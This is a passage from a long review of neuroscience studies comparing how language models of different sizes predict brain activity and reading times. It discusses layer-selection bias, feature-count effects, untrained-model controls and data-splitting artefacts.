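Across the families, encoding performance rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling of parameters added about the same amount. If GPT-2 follows that curve, about two fifths of the gain from small to XL comes between small and medium, and only a little more than a quarter between large and XL. A laboratory that used GPT-2 large to save computation would then lose little encoding performance.

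It is less clear how this gain compares with the differences between people. The 160 electrodes came from eight patients, and the researchers compared models with paired tests across electrodes. Electrodes in the same patient are not independent, so a small $p$-value shows that the difference is consistent across these electrodes, but it is weaker evidence that the difference would appear in a ninth patient.

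### Concepts in sentences, word clouds and pictures

Ryskina and colleagues found no such trend. They tested whether language models predict activity in brain areas that represent a concept regardless of how a person encounters it. They used recordings of 17 people from the project that produced Pereira2018, but from an earlier experiment with 180 concepts, such as "bird", "argument" and "dissolve".

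Each person had three scanning sessions. In one, they read sentences with the concept word in bold. In another, they saw the word in a cloud of related words, and in the third, they saw it with a picture. Each concept appeared four to six times per session, for three seconds at a time, with a new sentence, picture or cloud arrangement each time. Their task was to think about the word's meaning in that context.

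For every voxel, the researchers averaged the responses to each concept within a session. This gave three lists of 180 numbers, $\beta_S$ for sentences, $\beta_P$ for pictures and $\beta_{WC}$ for word clouds. They defined the voxel's semantic consistency as the average correlation between the lists:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[r(\beta_S,\beta_P) + r(\beta_S,\beta_{WC}) + r(\beta_{WC},\beta_P)\right].$$

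A voxel has a high $C$ if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three forms. A voxel counted as consistent if it scored above chance in both of two separate halves of the data. These voxels clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere: the superior temporal lobe, the inferior frontal lobe and the ventral temporal lobe, which is involved in vision. The superior temporal region responded much more to sentences than to nonwords. The inferior frontal region responded only slightly more to sentences, and the ventral region responded more to nonwords.

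The researchers then fitted ridge regressions with features from 15 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Across 360 areas of the cortex, encoding performance was higher where consistent voxels were more common, with a correlation of 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. This partly reflects cleaner recordings in those areas, and dividing by an estimated noise ceiling lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.63. For pictures, which only the models with image input could process, the correlation was 0.17, because those models also predicted activity in visual areas that respond to images but not consistently to concepts.

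In the ventral region, encoding performance rose with semantic consistency but was unrelated to how strongly a voxel preferred sentences to nonwords. Language models can therefore predict activity in areas that have little to do with language itself, which studies restricted to the language network can't show.

Encoding performance differed so little between models that Ryskina and colleagues averaged over them for their main results, but they also give some figures for each size. They divided the voxels of each region into quarters, by semantic consistency and by preference for sentences, and measured how encoding performance correlated with each ranking. The averages over sentences and word clouds were as follows.

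| Region and ranking | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior temporal, consistency | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.02 |
| Superior temporal, language | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.05 |
| Inferior frontal, consistency | 0.38 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |
| Inferior frontal, language | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
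| Ventral temporal, consistency | 0.27 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Ventral temporal, language | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |

None of the rows increases steadily from small to XL, and the differences are mostly within the margins of error. But these correlations measure where in a region a model predicts well, not how well it predicts, so doubling a model's encoding performance in every voxel would leave them unchanged.

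Ryskina and colleagues suggest that their regression was too flexible to reveal differences between models. It used the best layer and the best way of combining tokens for each model and region, and a new penalty for every fold. They therefore also used representational similarity analysis, which fits no weights. For each of the 16,110 pairs of concepts, they measured the difference between the two brain responses and the difference between the model's two vectors, then correlated the two sets of differences. Every model scored well above a baseline with shuffled concepts, but the scores still showed no clear trend with size in GPT-2 or the newer Qwen2.5 family.

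So a flexible regression can't be the whole explanation, and the material may matter more. Participants concentrated on one word at a time, and the similarity analysis averaged over all the sentences for a concept, which removes most context-specific information. If GPT-2 small already has good features for single words, a larger model adds little. In the podcast, each word had up to 1,024 tokens of context, and a larger model may make better use of it. Testing all four sizes on the same recordings with short and long contexts would show whether context is the reason.

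### Choosing among 12 layers or 48

All four studies report each model's best layer, which can favour deeper models. Suppose that every layer of a model has the same true encoding performance $s$. The measured scores differ from it by random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected score of the best of $L$ layers is

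$$E[\text{best}] = s + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_L ,$$

where $m_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.27 for the six layers of distilGPT-2, 1.63 for the 12 of GPT-2 small, 1.95 for 24, 2.12 for 36 and 2.23 for the 48 of GPT-2 XL. Five models with exactly the same fit would therefore tend to line up in order of size.

The size of the bias depends on $\rho$ and $\sigma$. If the errors were independent, GPT-2 XL would gain $0.60\sigma$ over GPT-2 small. But all the layers are scored against the same noisy recording, and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so $\rho$ is probably high. At $\rho = 0.9$ the advantage falls to $0.19\sigma$. It shrinks further if a few layers are clearly better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which layer scores highest.

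The error $\sigma$ is small when researchers choose one layer for a whole dataset, because they average over many voxels before comparing layers. It is larger when they choose a layer separately for each electrode, as Hong and colleagues did. They took the highest score over all layers and 161 time lags, which makes 1,932 candidates per electrode for GPT-2 small and 7,728 for GPT-2 XL. Most of these are near-duplicates. As a rough guide, a correlation over 5,000 words has an error of about 0.014 if the words count as independent observations. At $\rho = 0.9$, the choice of layer would then give XL an advantage of about 0.003. This advantage is small, but the real difference between two neighbouring sizes may be small too.

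The standard remedy is to choose the layer using separate validation data. Doing so barely changed the results of Hadidi and colleagues. Schrimpf and colleagues ran a similar check, but neither check covers cases where the layer is chosen separately for each electrode.

Another remedy is to give every model the same number of candidate layers, for example by testing only every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL. Hadidi and colleagues similarly gave their simple baseline models 48 settings to match XL's 48 layers. Fixing the layer in advance also removes the bias but can create a new one. Hong and colleagues found that the best layer comes relatively earlier in larger models, so always using the middle layer, for example, may suit one size better than another.

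### Surprisal reverses the order

Surprisal avoids the problems of width and layer choice because every version of GPT-2 gives one surprisal value per word, taken from the model's output.

Researchers have mostly tested surprisal by how well it predicts reading times. In early studies, better language models gave better predictions, as *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) recounts. In 2018, for example, Goodkind and Bicknell compared recurrent networks with n-gram models, which estimate the next word from counts of short word sequences, and found that models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better.

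Within GPT-2, the order is reversed. Adding surprisal from GPT-2 small to a statistical model of reading times improved the model most, followed by surprisal from medium, large and XL. The reading times came from two datasets, one from people who revealed a text word by word and one from eye tracking.

The word-by-word reading times come from the same collection of stories that Schrimpf and colleagues used for their regressions on hidden states, in which models with lower perplexity generally did better. The results may differ because the two tests require different things of the model. Surprisal has to be high for the words that slow people down, and a model that predicts some of those words better than people do will give them too low a value. A regression on 1,600 features can fit its own weights to the reading times, so it can succeed even if the model's predictions differ from a human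 reader's.

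## 2023 to 2026: models larger than GPT-2, and the number of features

GPT-2 XL is about twelve times the size of GPT-2 small. Other model families span a range of more than a thousandfold, which makes a trend easier to see. Most studies of these families find that larger models predict brain responses better, but the gain is small, and in several datasets it stops well before the largest models. Larger models are also wider, so they give the regression more features, and researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from these extra features.

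### A few percent for each tenfold increase in size

Antonello and colleagues compared six models from OPT, a family that Meta released in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The smallest has 12 layers and a width of 768, like GPT-2 small. Meta trained all six on the same amount of text. Each of the three participants listened to about 95 podcast stories for fitting the regressions and three for testing them. Each model's score came from its best layer.

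Encoding performance rose by about 4.4% for every tenfold increase in model size and levelled off at about 30 billion parameters. This percentage is relative, so a correlation of 0.100 becomes about 0.104. Performance improved most in prefrontal and parietal areas.

The abstract of the same paper gives an increase of about 15% between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, or about 6% for each tenfold increase in size. This doesn't match the slope of 4.4%, which would give a total of 10% to 11% over those 2.4 orders of magnitude. The slope is probably lower because the researchers fitted one line to all six sizes, including the two largest models, which brought no further gain.

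GPT-2's four sizes span 1.1 orders of magnitude in parameter count, so on these slopes GPT-2 XL should do 5% to 7% better than GPT-2 small, but only 1% to 2% better than GPT-2 large.

Differences this small are hard to detect in the older datasets. GPT-2 XL had a raw correlation of about 0.06 on Blank2014, so a 5% gain would be about 0.003. For one brain region in one person, a correlation over 1,317 scans has a standard error of about 0.028, even if every scan is an independent observation. Comparing two models on the same scans cancels some of this error, but if their predictions correlate at 0.9, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about 0.012, four times the expected gain. Averaging over regions and people reduces the error further, but not by much with only five people and neighbouring regions that share noise.

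The amount of brain data affects encoding performance far more than model size does. With the smallest OPT model, ten times as many training stories raised encoding performance by 122%. If that rate held from any starting point, about 15% more stories would help as much as replacing GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL. More stories help the regression estimate its weights without changing the language model, so a low score can mean that the regression had too little data, even if the model has the right features.

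Antonello and colleagues also found an artefact that could be larger than the effect of model size. With up to 512 tokens of context, a hidden state contains information about whether the story has only just begun. Responses in some voxels drift during the first minute of a scan, and a regression can use this information to predict the drift. This inflated encoding performance by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory cortex, so the researchers excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story from the scores.

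### The same trend in electrode recordings

Hong and colleagues' podcast study compared models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, using data from 160 electrodes. Encoding performance rose logarithmically with model size, but the rise ended earlier, at about 7 billion parameters. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model did worse than smaller ones.

The four model families in this study differ in context length and training text as well as size. The maximum context is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, 2,048 for GPT-Neo and OPT, and 4,096 for Llama 2. Hong and colleagues gave every model the longest context it allowed, so a comparison between families mixes the effects of size, context and training text.

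To test the effect of size more cleanly, they used four models from the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 20 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI trained all four on the same text collection. The largest splits text into tokens differently from the others, so even this comparison doesn't isolate size completely.

Each of the three larger GPT-Neo models predicted activity significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. The 20-billion-parameter model outperformed the smallest in four of the five language regions tested. The exception was the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes. In Brodmann area 45, part of Broca's area, predictions stopped improving at 1.3 billion parameters.

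The largest model's advantage held at most time lags from two seconds before a word to about half a second after it. Two seconds before a word, the brain is still responding to earlier words, so part of the advantage probably comes from information about the preceding text that the largest model's hidden states retain. The time at which each electrode was most predictable did not change significantly with model size.

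### The best layer comes relatively earlier

In the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 12 layers, encoding performance peaked at about layer 9, three quarters of the way through. In the largest, which has 44 layers, most electrodes peaked in the first quarter, by layer 11. So the best layer stayed at about the same distance from the input, and most of the added layers came after it.

Hong and colleagues explain this with Cheng and Antonello's two-phase account. A larger model seems to need no more layers than a small one to build abstract features of the text. Its remaining layers may specialise in prediction or do little useful work. If this is right, the gain with size must come mainly from richer or more numerous features at a similar depth.

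The shift varies between families. In Antonello and colleagues' fMRI data, the best layer was the 9th of 12 in the smallest OPT model and the 33rd of 48 in the 30-billion-parameter one, so its relative position barely changed. In the 33-billion-parameter model from LLaMA, another Meta family, they used the 18th of 60 layers. Hong and colleagues found that the best layer's relative position tended to fall as models grew in all four of their families, but at different rates.

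The shift also affects studies that compare the order of a model's layers with the order of processing in the brain, as Goldstein and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. In the smallest GPT-Neo model, electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus peaked in earlier layers than those in the inferior frontal gyrus. In the largest model, this order was no longer visible across all layers.

The order reappeared when Hong and colleagues considered only electrodes whose best layer was in the first half of the network. On average, the best layer was 22% of the way through the model for the middle superior temporal gyrus and 37% for Brodmann area 44, the other part of Broca's area. The standard deviations were between 10 and 18 percentage points, so the regions' best layers overlapped a great deal. A study that used only a very large model, and all its layers, might have missed the order.

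### Size compared with instruction tuning

Developers also improve models by instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and suitable responses. In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether this improves the fit to the brain as much as size does. Fifty people read five science articles one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner while a camera tracked their eyes.

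The researchers used attention weights instead of hidden states. These weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights, so every pair of words had one feature per head. The researchers used these features to predict brain activity and how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to another. They fitted the regressions on 133 sentences and tested them on the remaining 15.

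Larger models predicted both measures better, from GPT-2 large to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The four sizes of GPT-2 did not differ significantly in predicting eye movements. Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA, did no better than LLaMA models of the same size. The tuning had clearly changed them, since adding an instruction such as "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before the text changed their attention much more than it changed LLaMA's. The researchers found the same pattern with newer LLaMA models and fMRI recordings of people listening to a Chinese audiobook.

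Gao and colleagues report no apparent diminishing returns up to 65 billion parameters, but their brain maps show a less regular trend. The table gives the number of points on the surface of the left hemisphere where the larger LLaMA model predicted better.

| Comparison | Points | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion over 7 billion | 1,096 | below 0.001 |
| 30 billion over 13 billion | 69 | 0.051 |
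| 65 billion over 30 billion | 1,734 | 0.007 |

For the main analysis, the researchers subtracted simple attention patterns that all the models share, such as attending to the previous word. Without this step, neither of the first two comparisons was significant.

The number of features grows with size here too, since GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, GPT-2 XL has 25, and the LLaMA models have between 32 and 64. The model with 13 billion parameters fitted the brain better than the one with 7 billion, even though they predicted the next word in these sentences equally well. Their average losses were 4.873 and 4.876, according to the supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. The larger model's eight extra heads per layer might explain its better fit, since better next-word prediction can't.

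The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 fMRI studies, cites one that found an average gain of 6% from instruction tuning and another that also found an advantage. Gao and colleagues may have found no advantage because they used attention weights. Tuning could change the hidden states in ways that matter for predicting brain activity while leaving the attention weights mostly unchanged.

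### Features and time points

Antonello and colleagues suggested that the regression might have caused their plateau. With four delays, the number of features is four times the model's width, while each person's data has about 33,000 time points.

| Model | Width | Features with four delays | Time points per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3,072 | 10.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 6,400 | 5.2 |
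| OPT, 13 billion | 5,120 | 20,480 | 1.6 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 7,168 | 28,672 | 1.2 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 9,216 | 36,864 | 0.9 |
| OPT, 175 billion | 12,288 | 49,152 | 0.7 |

The GPT-2 rows show how many features those models would have provided in the same setup. The plateau begins at about the model size at which features start to outnumber time points.

Ordinary least squares shows why this matters. Suppose that a voxel's response is a weighted sum of $p$ normally distributed features plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a researcher estimates the weights from $n$ time points, with $n$ greater than $p+1$, errors in the weights add an expected squared error of

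$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

to each new prediction. With 33,000 time points, this is about $0.24\sigma^2$ for the 6,400 features of GPT-2 XL, but $6.6\sigma^2$ for the 28,672 features of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. The error grows without limit as $p$ approaches $n$.

Antonello and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty avoids this explosion but also removes some of the real signal. A wider model therefore improves encoding performance only if its extra features add enough information to make up for that loss. If the two effects balance, the curve is flat, even though the wider model may contain more information about the brain's response. With enough recordings, the curve would rise again.

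The ECoG study offers some support for this explanation. Hong and colleagues fitted each regression on about 4,500 words and used no delayed copies. Their plateau began near 7 billion parameters, where models typically have a width of 4,096. At 13 billion parameters the width is 5,120, which is more than the number of words. With less data the plateau came earlier, again at about the point where features outnumber observations.

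Antonello and colleagues also tested Whisper, a family of speech-recognition models whose largest version supplies only 5,120 features with four delays. Encoding performance rose by 32% for every tenfold increase in model size and did not level off, although the low scores of the smallest versions inflate that figure.

Two other results don't fit this explanation as well. Antonello and colleagues fitted the regressions on a single story, which provides only a few hundred time points. Both the smallest OPT model and the 30-billion-parameter one then had many times more features than time points, but the larger model still predicted responses better in all three people. Having more features than time points is therefore not enough to cancel the advantage of size.

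The other result comes from *Mind the Gap* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which used the same fMRI recordings with four LLaMA models. Encoding performance was about the same from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. With four delays, the smallest model supplies 16,384 features, half the number of time points, and the largest supplies 32,768, slightly fewer than the time points. Performance was therefore flat across these models even though none had more features than time points.

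Ridge regression has no sharp threshold at that point anyway. It depends on the effective number of features,

$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda)=\sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty and the $d_j$ are the singular values of the feature matrix, which measure how much the features vary in each independent direction. A direction with little variation counts for almost nothing. Hidden states are highly correlated, and so are their delayed copies, so the effective number can be far below the width. The problem can then get worse gradually, and at different rates in different model families.

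### Other explanations for the plateau

The plateau in Han and colleagues' data may also be partly an illusion. For one test story, they list a normalised correlation of 0.298 for Antonello and colleagues' encoding model, built from the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, and 0.291 for their own, built from the 7-billion-parameter version. This difference of 2.5% is close to the 3% expected if performance rises by 4.4% for each tenfold increase in model size, so the comparison fits slow, continued growth as well as it fits a plateau.

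Han and colleagues found that newer versions of LLaMA, which Meta trained on more text, brought no significant gain either. Replacing the regression with a small neural network that predicted a compressed version of the brain data helped more, raising the normalised correlation for the 7-billion-parameter model by 6%.

The largest models kept getting better at predicting the words of the podcast after their encoding performance had levelled off. Hong and colleagues proposed that this further improvement may concern rare words and constructions, which occur too seldom in 5,000 words to affect the encoding score. If either this explanation or the one based on width is correct, the plateau should move with more data. Researchers could distinguish between them by using texts with more rare constructions but the same number of words. If width is the cause, the plateau should stay where it is.

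Next-word prediction in the OPT models also improved less at the largest sizes. Antonello and colleagues give perplexities of 35.9 at 125 million parameters, 22.5 at 1.3 billion, 18.2 at 13 billion, 17.4 at 30 billion and 16.6 at 66 billion. Most of the improvement came by 13 billion parameters, so if encoding performance depends on how well a model has learned the language, it would also rise more slowly after that.

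The noise ceiling can explain the plateau only in some brain areas. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model came close to the ceiling in the precuneus and higher auditory cortex, but was still well below it in the angular gyrus and parts of prefrontal cortex.

### Reducing every model to 50 features

All these explanations for the plateau assume that larger models have more information to offer, but the rise below the plateau could itself come from the number of features. Hong and colleagues tested this by using principal component analysis to find the 50 directions in which the hidden states varied most. They described each hidden state by its position along those directions and fitted an ordinary least squares regression on the resulting 50 numbers.

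With 50 features and about 4,500 words, errors in the weights add only about 1% of the noise variance, whatever the model's size. Encoding performance was much lower than with the full hidden states, but the trend with size remained. *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025), a commentary on the study by Gao and colleagues, cites this kind of result as evidence that the effect of size isn't simply overfitting. Nastase also worked on the ECoG study.

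One detail of the method needs checking. Hong and colleagues write that they computed the components "separately on the training and testing set" to prevent information from leaking between the two. The standard way to prevent leakage is to find the directions in the training data and use the same directions for the test data. Let the columns of $V_{\text{train}}$ and $V_{\text{test}}$ be the directions found in each set, and let $w$ be the weights learned on the training components. The standard prediction and the one they describe are

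$$\hat y_{\text{standard}} = X_{\text{test}}V_{\text{train}}\,w, \qquad \hat y_{\text{separate}} = X_{\text{test}}V_{\text{test}}\,w .$$

These agree only if the two sets of directions match. The third component of the training text might be the fourth in the test text, or point the opposite way. The regression would then apply its weights to the wrong features.

Such a mismatch would mostly lower the scores, which may partly explain why they were so low. It is unlikely to produce a good prediction by accident. It could still distort the trend, because if the strongest directions are more stable from passage to passage in larger models, those models' scores would fall less. The sentence may also be a loose description of the standard method. The researchers have published their code, so others can check this and repeat the analysis with the training directions alone.

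Even a correct version of this control only gives every model the same number of regression weights. The 50 numbers still come from networks of different sizes. A larger network mixes the preceding words in more ways, even before training, and its 50 strongest directions might be more useful for that reason. Hong and colleagues showed that training matters for the smallest GPT-Neo model, which beat an untrained copy at every layer, but they did not report results for untrained versions of the larger models.

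### Subtracting an untrained model of the same width

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) compared trained and untrained models across a wide range of sizes. It used three sets of reading times and two sets of fMRI recordings, Pereira2018 and one from 78 people who listened to stories.

They first tested 25 trained models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, using the last layer of each. Larger models did significantly better on three of the five datasets, including Pereira2018. On the fMRI recordings of stories there was no significant trend.

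They then turned to Pythia, whose developers published each model's weights from before training as well as after. The sizes ran from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the widths from 512 to 5,120. For each size $N$, the gain from training is the difference between two correlations:

$$G(N)=r_{\text{trained}}(N)-r_{\text{untrained}}(N).$$

Larger untrained models predicted the data better than smaller ones on four of the five datasets, at every depth tested. The gain from training shrank as size increased in all 20 combinations of dataset and depth, and the trend was significant in 14 of them. On both fMRI datasets and one of the reading datasets, the gain fell to about zero at a few billion parameters.

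The paper's full title says that larger models predict the data "more poorly" once the number of features is controlled. This refers to the trained models' advantage over untrained models of the same width, which fell as size increased. The trained models' own scores generally rose with size.

Lin and colleagues explain the success of untrained models with reservoir computing, a technique in which a fixed random network turns a sequence into many different mixtures of its recent inputs. A linear regression then picks out the useful mixtures, and a larger network provides more mixtures to choose from. The researchers even suggest that very large untrained networks might be better models of expectation in sentence processing than trained ones.

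That suggestion goes beyond the evidence, especially for Pereira2018. There the researchers had about 308 training sentences from one experiment and 195 from the other, so even the narrowest Pythia model had more features than sentences. In this situation, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and software usually picks the set with the smallest weights. For independent features of equal variance, the error that noise then adds to a new prediction is

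$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1},\qquad p>n+1 .$$

With 308 sentences, this falls from about $1.5\sigma^2$ at 512 features to $0.06\sigma^2$ at 5,120. Real hidden states are correlated, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But they show that a wider model can predict better because noise affects the regression less, even if the extra features contain nothing new about language.

Subtracting the untrained model's score should remove this effect, but removes it fully only if the trained and untrained models have the same effective number of features. Training changes how the features correlate, so models of equal width can still differ in this number.

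Lin and colleagues also tried ridge regression, with penalties of 0.1 and 1, and the results barely changed. These penalties are tiny compared with the sum of each standardised feature's squared values, which was about the number of training rows (at least 195, and tens of thousands or more on some datasets). Hadidi and colleagues searched penalties up to $2^{19}$, or 524,288. A well-chosen penalty might help trained and untrained models by different amounts, so the gain could shrink less, or more, than it did here.

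A gain of zero from the subtraction also doesn't rule out that training added new information, because two models can have the same correlation with the brain data and still predict different parts of it. To test for new information, a researcher could measure the variance that only the trained features explain, as Antonello and Huth did for the last layer of GPT-2 small. This would need a separate penalty for each set of features and more data than Pereira2018 provides.

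### Why the controls can disagree

The component control and the untrained control measure different things, so their results can both be right. Here is an example with invented correlations.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Hong and colleagues found that the large trained model predicts neural responses better than the small one. Lin and colleagues found that training improves prediction less in the large model. The large model's whole advantage therefore comes from how well it predicts before training.

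Reducing every model's features to 50 components removes the advantage larger models get from having more regression weights to fit, but not whatever a larger network contributes before training. It also discards the weaker components, which may contain much of what a large model has learned. Subtracting an untrained model's score removes the architecture's contribution, but not any effect of width that differs between trained and untrained hidden states.

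Lin and colleagues mention another control, in which AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the same number of units from each network, using a method based on the tasks that locate the language network in people. With that control, the fit neither rose nor fell with model size. The selected units, like the components, give every regression the same number of features, so the two results must differ because of which features each method keeps, or because of the models and data.

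The studies by Hong and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues also differ in other ways. Hong and colleagues used ECoG, chose the best layer for each electrode, tuned the ridge penalty for the full hidden states and held out whole segments of the podcast. Lin and colleagues used fMRI and reading times, compared fixed depths and used weak penalties or none. They split the story recordings into 30-second chunks and divided these between the training and test sets, so a test chunk could come from the middle of a passage used for training. This may especially help untrained models, because their features reflect little besides word identity, position and the mix of recent words.

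Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by combining the two controls on one dataset. They would take trained and untrained models of every size, reduce their features to the same number of components using directions from the training data, and test them on whole held-out stories. If the trained models still improved with size but the untrained ones no longer did, the rise would have to come from what larger models learn. If both improved equally, the architecture would be enough to explain the rise.

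## 2024 to 2026: re-analysis with stricter tests and simple baselines

Researchers who compare model sizes, as in the 2021 ranking, assume that encoding performance reflects how well a model represents language. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this assumption on the three datasets from 2021. Feghhi and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in 2024, and Hadidi and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Communications* in April 2026. Idan Blank, who co-authored the 2021 study, worked on both versions. Simple features, such as a sentence's position in its passage and the number of words in it, explained much of GPT-2 XL's encoding performance on these datasets.

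### Why shuffled splits mislead

Brain signals recorded close together in time resemble each other (autocorrelation), partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Blood oxygen changes slowly, and a person may be more alert during one passage than the next.

With a shuffled split of Pereira2018, the second sentence of a passage can be in the test set while the first and third are in the training set. The regression can then estimate the response to the second sentence fairly well by predicting a value close to the responses to its neighbours. This requires features that show which sentences belong together, but the features don't have to encode what the sentences mean. GPT-2's hidden states show which sentences belong together because the sentences of a passage share a topic and the model processes each one with the preceding ones as context.

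Standard preprocessing doesn't remove the problem. In Pereira2018, a filter removed fluctuations with periods longer than about 200 seconds, but a four-sentence passage lasts only 36 seconds, so fluctuations on that timescale remain. Averaging over three readings weakens fluctuations unrelated to the text but doesn't eliminate them, because all the sentences of a passage were read on the same three occasions. In Blank2014, the filter also removed fluctuations with periods shorter than about 11 seconds, so scans two seconds apart are bound to be similar.

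### A baseline without any language

To measure how much this matters, the researchers built a set of features that contains no language, called the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM). A toy example with two passages, A and B, of three sentences each shows how it works.

Start by giving each of the six sentences a feature of its own, which is 1 for that sentence and 0 for the other five. No two sentences have anything in common yet, so a regression can't carry over what it learns from one to another. Then blur the features within each passage using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) filter. If the filter has width $\sigma$, a sentence $d$ places away from another gets the value $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ on the other's feature. With $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.61 for direct neighbours and 0.14 for sentences two places apart. (The actual software also rescales these values and treats the ends of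 a passage slightly differently.)

| Sentence | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1 |

Sentences from the same passage now have similar features, and sentences from different passages have none in common.

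Suppose a voxel responds a little more strongly throughout passage A, for whatever reason. Its responses are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in A, and −0.9, −1.2 and −1.1 in B. A shuffled split holds out the middle sentence of each passage. Ridge regression on the other four sentences, with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$, predicts

$$\hat y_{A2} = \frac{1.30}{2.02+\lambda}\,(y_{A1}+y_{A3}) \approx 0.43 \times (1.2+0.8) = 0.86 ,$$

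where 1.30 and 2.02 come from multiplying the rows of the table with each other. The true response is 0.9. For B2 the prediction is −0.86, and the true response is −1.2. Both predictions have the right sign and roughly the right size, although the features contain not one word of the text.

A contiguous split holds out all of passage B. Features f4 to f6 are then zero in all the training data, so ridge regression gives them zero weight. The prediction is therefore the same for every sentence in B and can't track differences between them, so OASM always scores zero on contiguous splits.

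Feghhi and colleagues found that the best filter width for Pereira2018 was 2.2 sentences, wide enough to make all the sentences in a short passage look much alike.

OASM's predictions may still depend partly on language. The sentences of a passage share a topic, so the brain may respond to them similarly because of their meaning. A shuffled split can't separate this effect from drifting attention or slow blood flow. But if OASM's features can match a language model's score, that score is not evidence that the model represents language as the brain does.

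### GPT-2 XL on both kinds of split

With shuffled splits, OASM predicted brain responses at least as well as GPT-2 XL on all three datasets. This held for both ordinary least squares and ridge regression, and for all three ways of combining tokens. On Blank2014, the preprint reports that OASM explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL.

Two sets of features can score equally well and still predict different parts of the response. The researchers therefore also fitted regressions on both sets together and calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's explained variance the simple features could account for:

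$$\Omega = \left(1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT-2 XL}}}\right)\times 100\% .$$

Suppose that GPT-2 XL explains 4% of the variance, the simple features explain 3.5%, and both together explain 4.3%. GPT-2 XL then adds 0.8 percentage points, a fifth of what it explains alone, so $\Omega$ is 80%. For OASM under shuffled splits, $\Omega$ was over 80% on Pereira2018, over 50% on Fedorenko2016 and nearly 100% on Blank2014. The lower figure for Fedorenko2016 makes sense because ECoG signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI signals.

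With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL's scores fell but stayed significantly above zero on average across participants, so its hidden states contain information that generalizes to new passages and sentences. The evidence is weakest for Blank2014, where the preprint found no brain region that GPT-2 XL predicted significantly better than a constant guess.

The type of split also changed which layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest. The table gives the correlation between the 48 layers' scores under shuffled splits and their scores under contiguous splits.

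| Dataset | Last token | Mean of tokens | Sum of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | −0.60 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Blank2014 | 0.46 | −0.65 | −0.44 |

On Pereira2018, the early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The contiguous result agrees with most work on other datasets. Shuffling therefore affects some scores more than others, which can distort comparisons between layers or models.

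### The ranking of models

Hadidi and colleagues then repeated the main 2021 comparisons with contiguous splits. They kept 36 of the original models and added recent ones, including four recurrent networks from the RWKV family. Static embeddings still did worse than all the language models on every dataset. But transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, did not consistently do better than transformers that read in both directions or the recurrent networks.

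Part of GPT-2's earlier lead came from representing each sentence by only its last token, the full stop. In GPT-2, only this token has access to the whole sentence, and its hidden state is used to predict the text that follows, so it is likely to summarize the sentence fairly well. In BERT and similar models, every token has access to the whole sentence, and training to fill in missing words creates little pressure for the full stop to summarize it. Using only that token probably discards much more of what BERT represents than of what GPT-2 represents.

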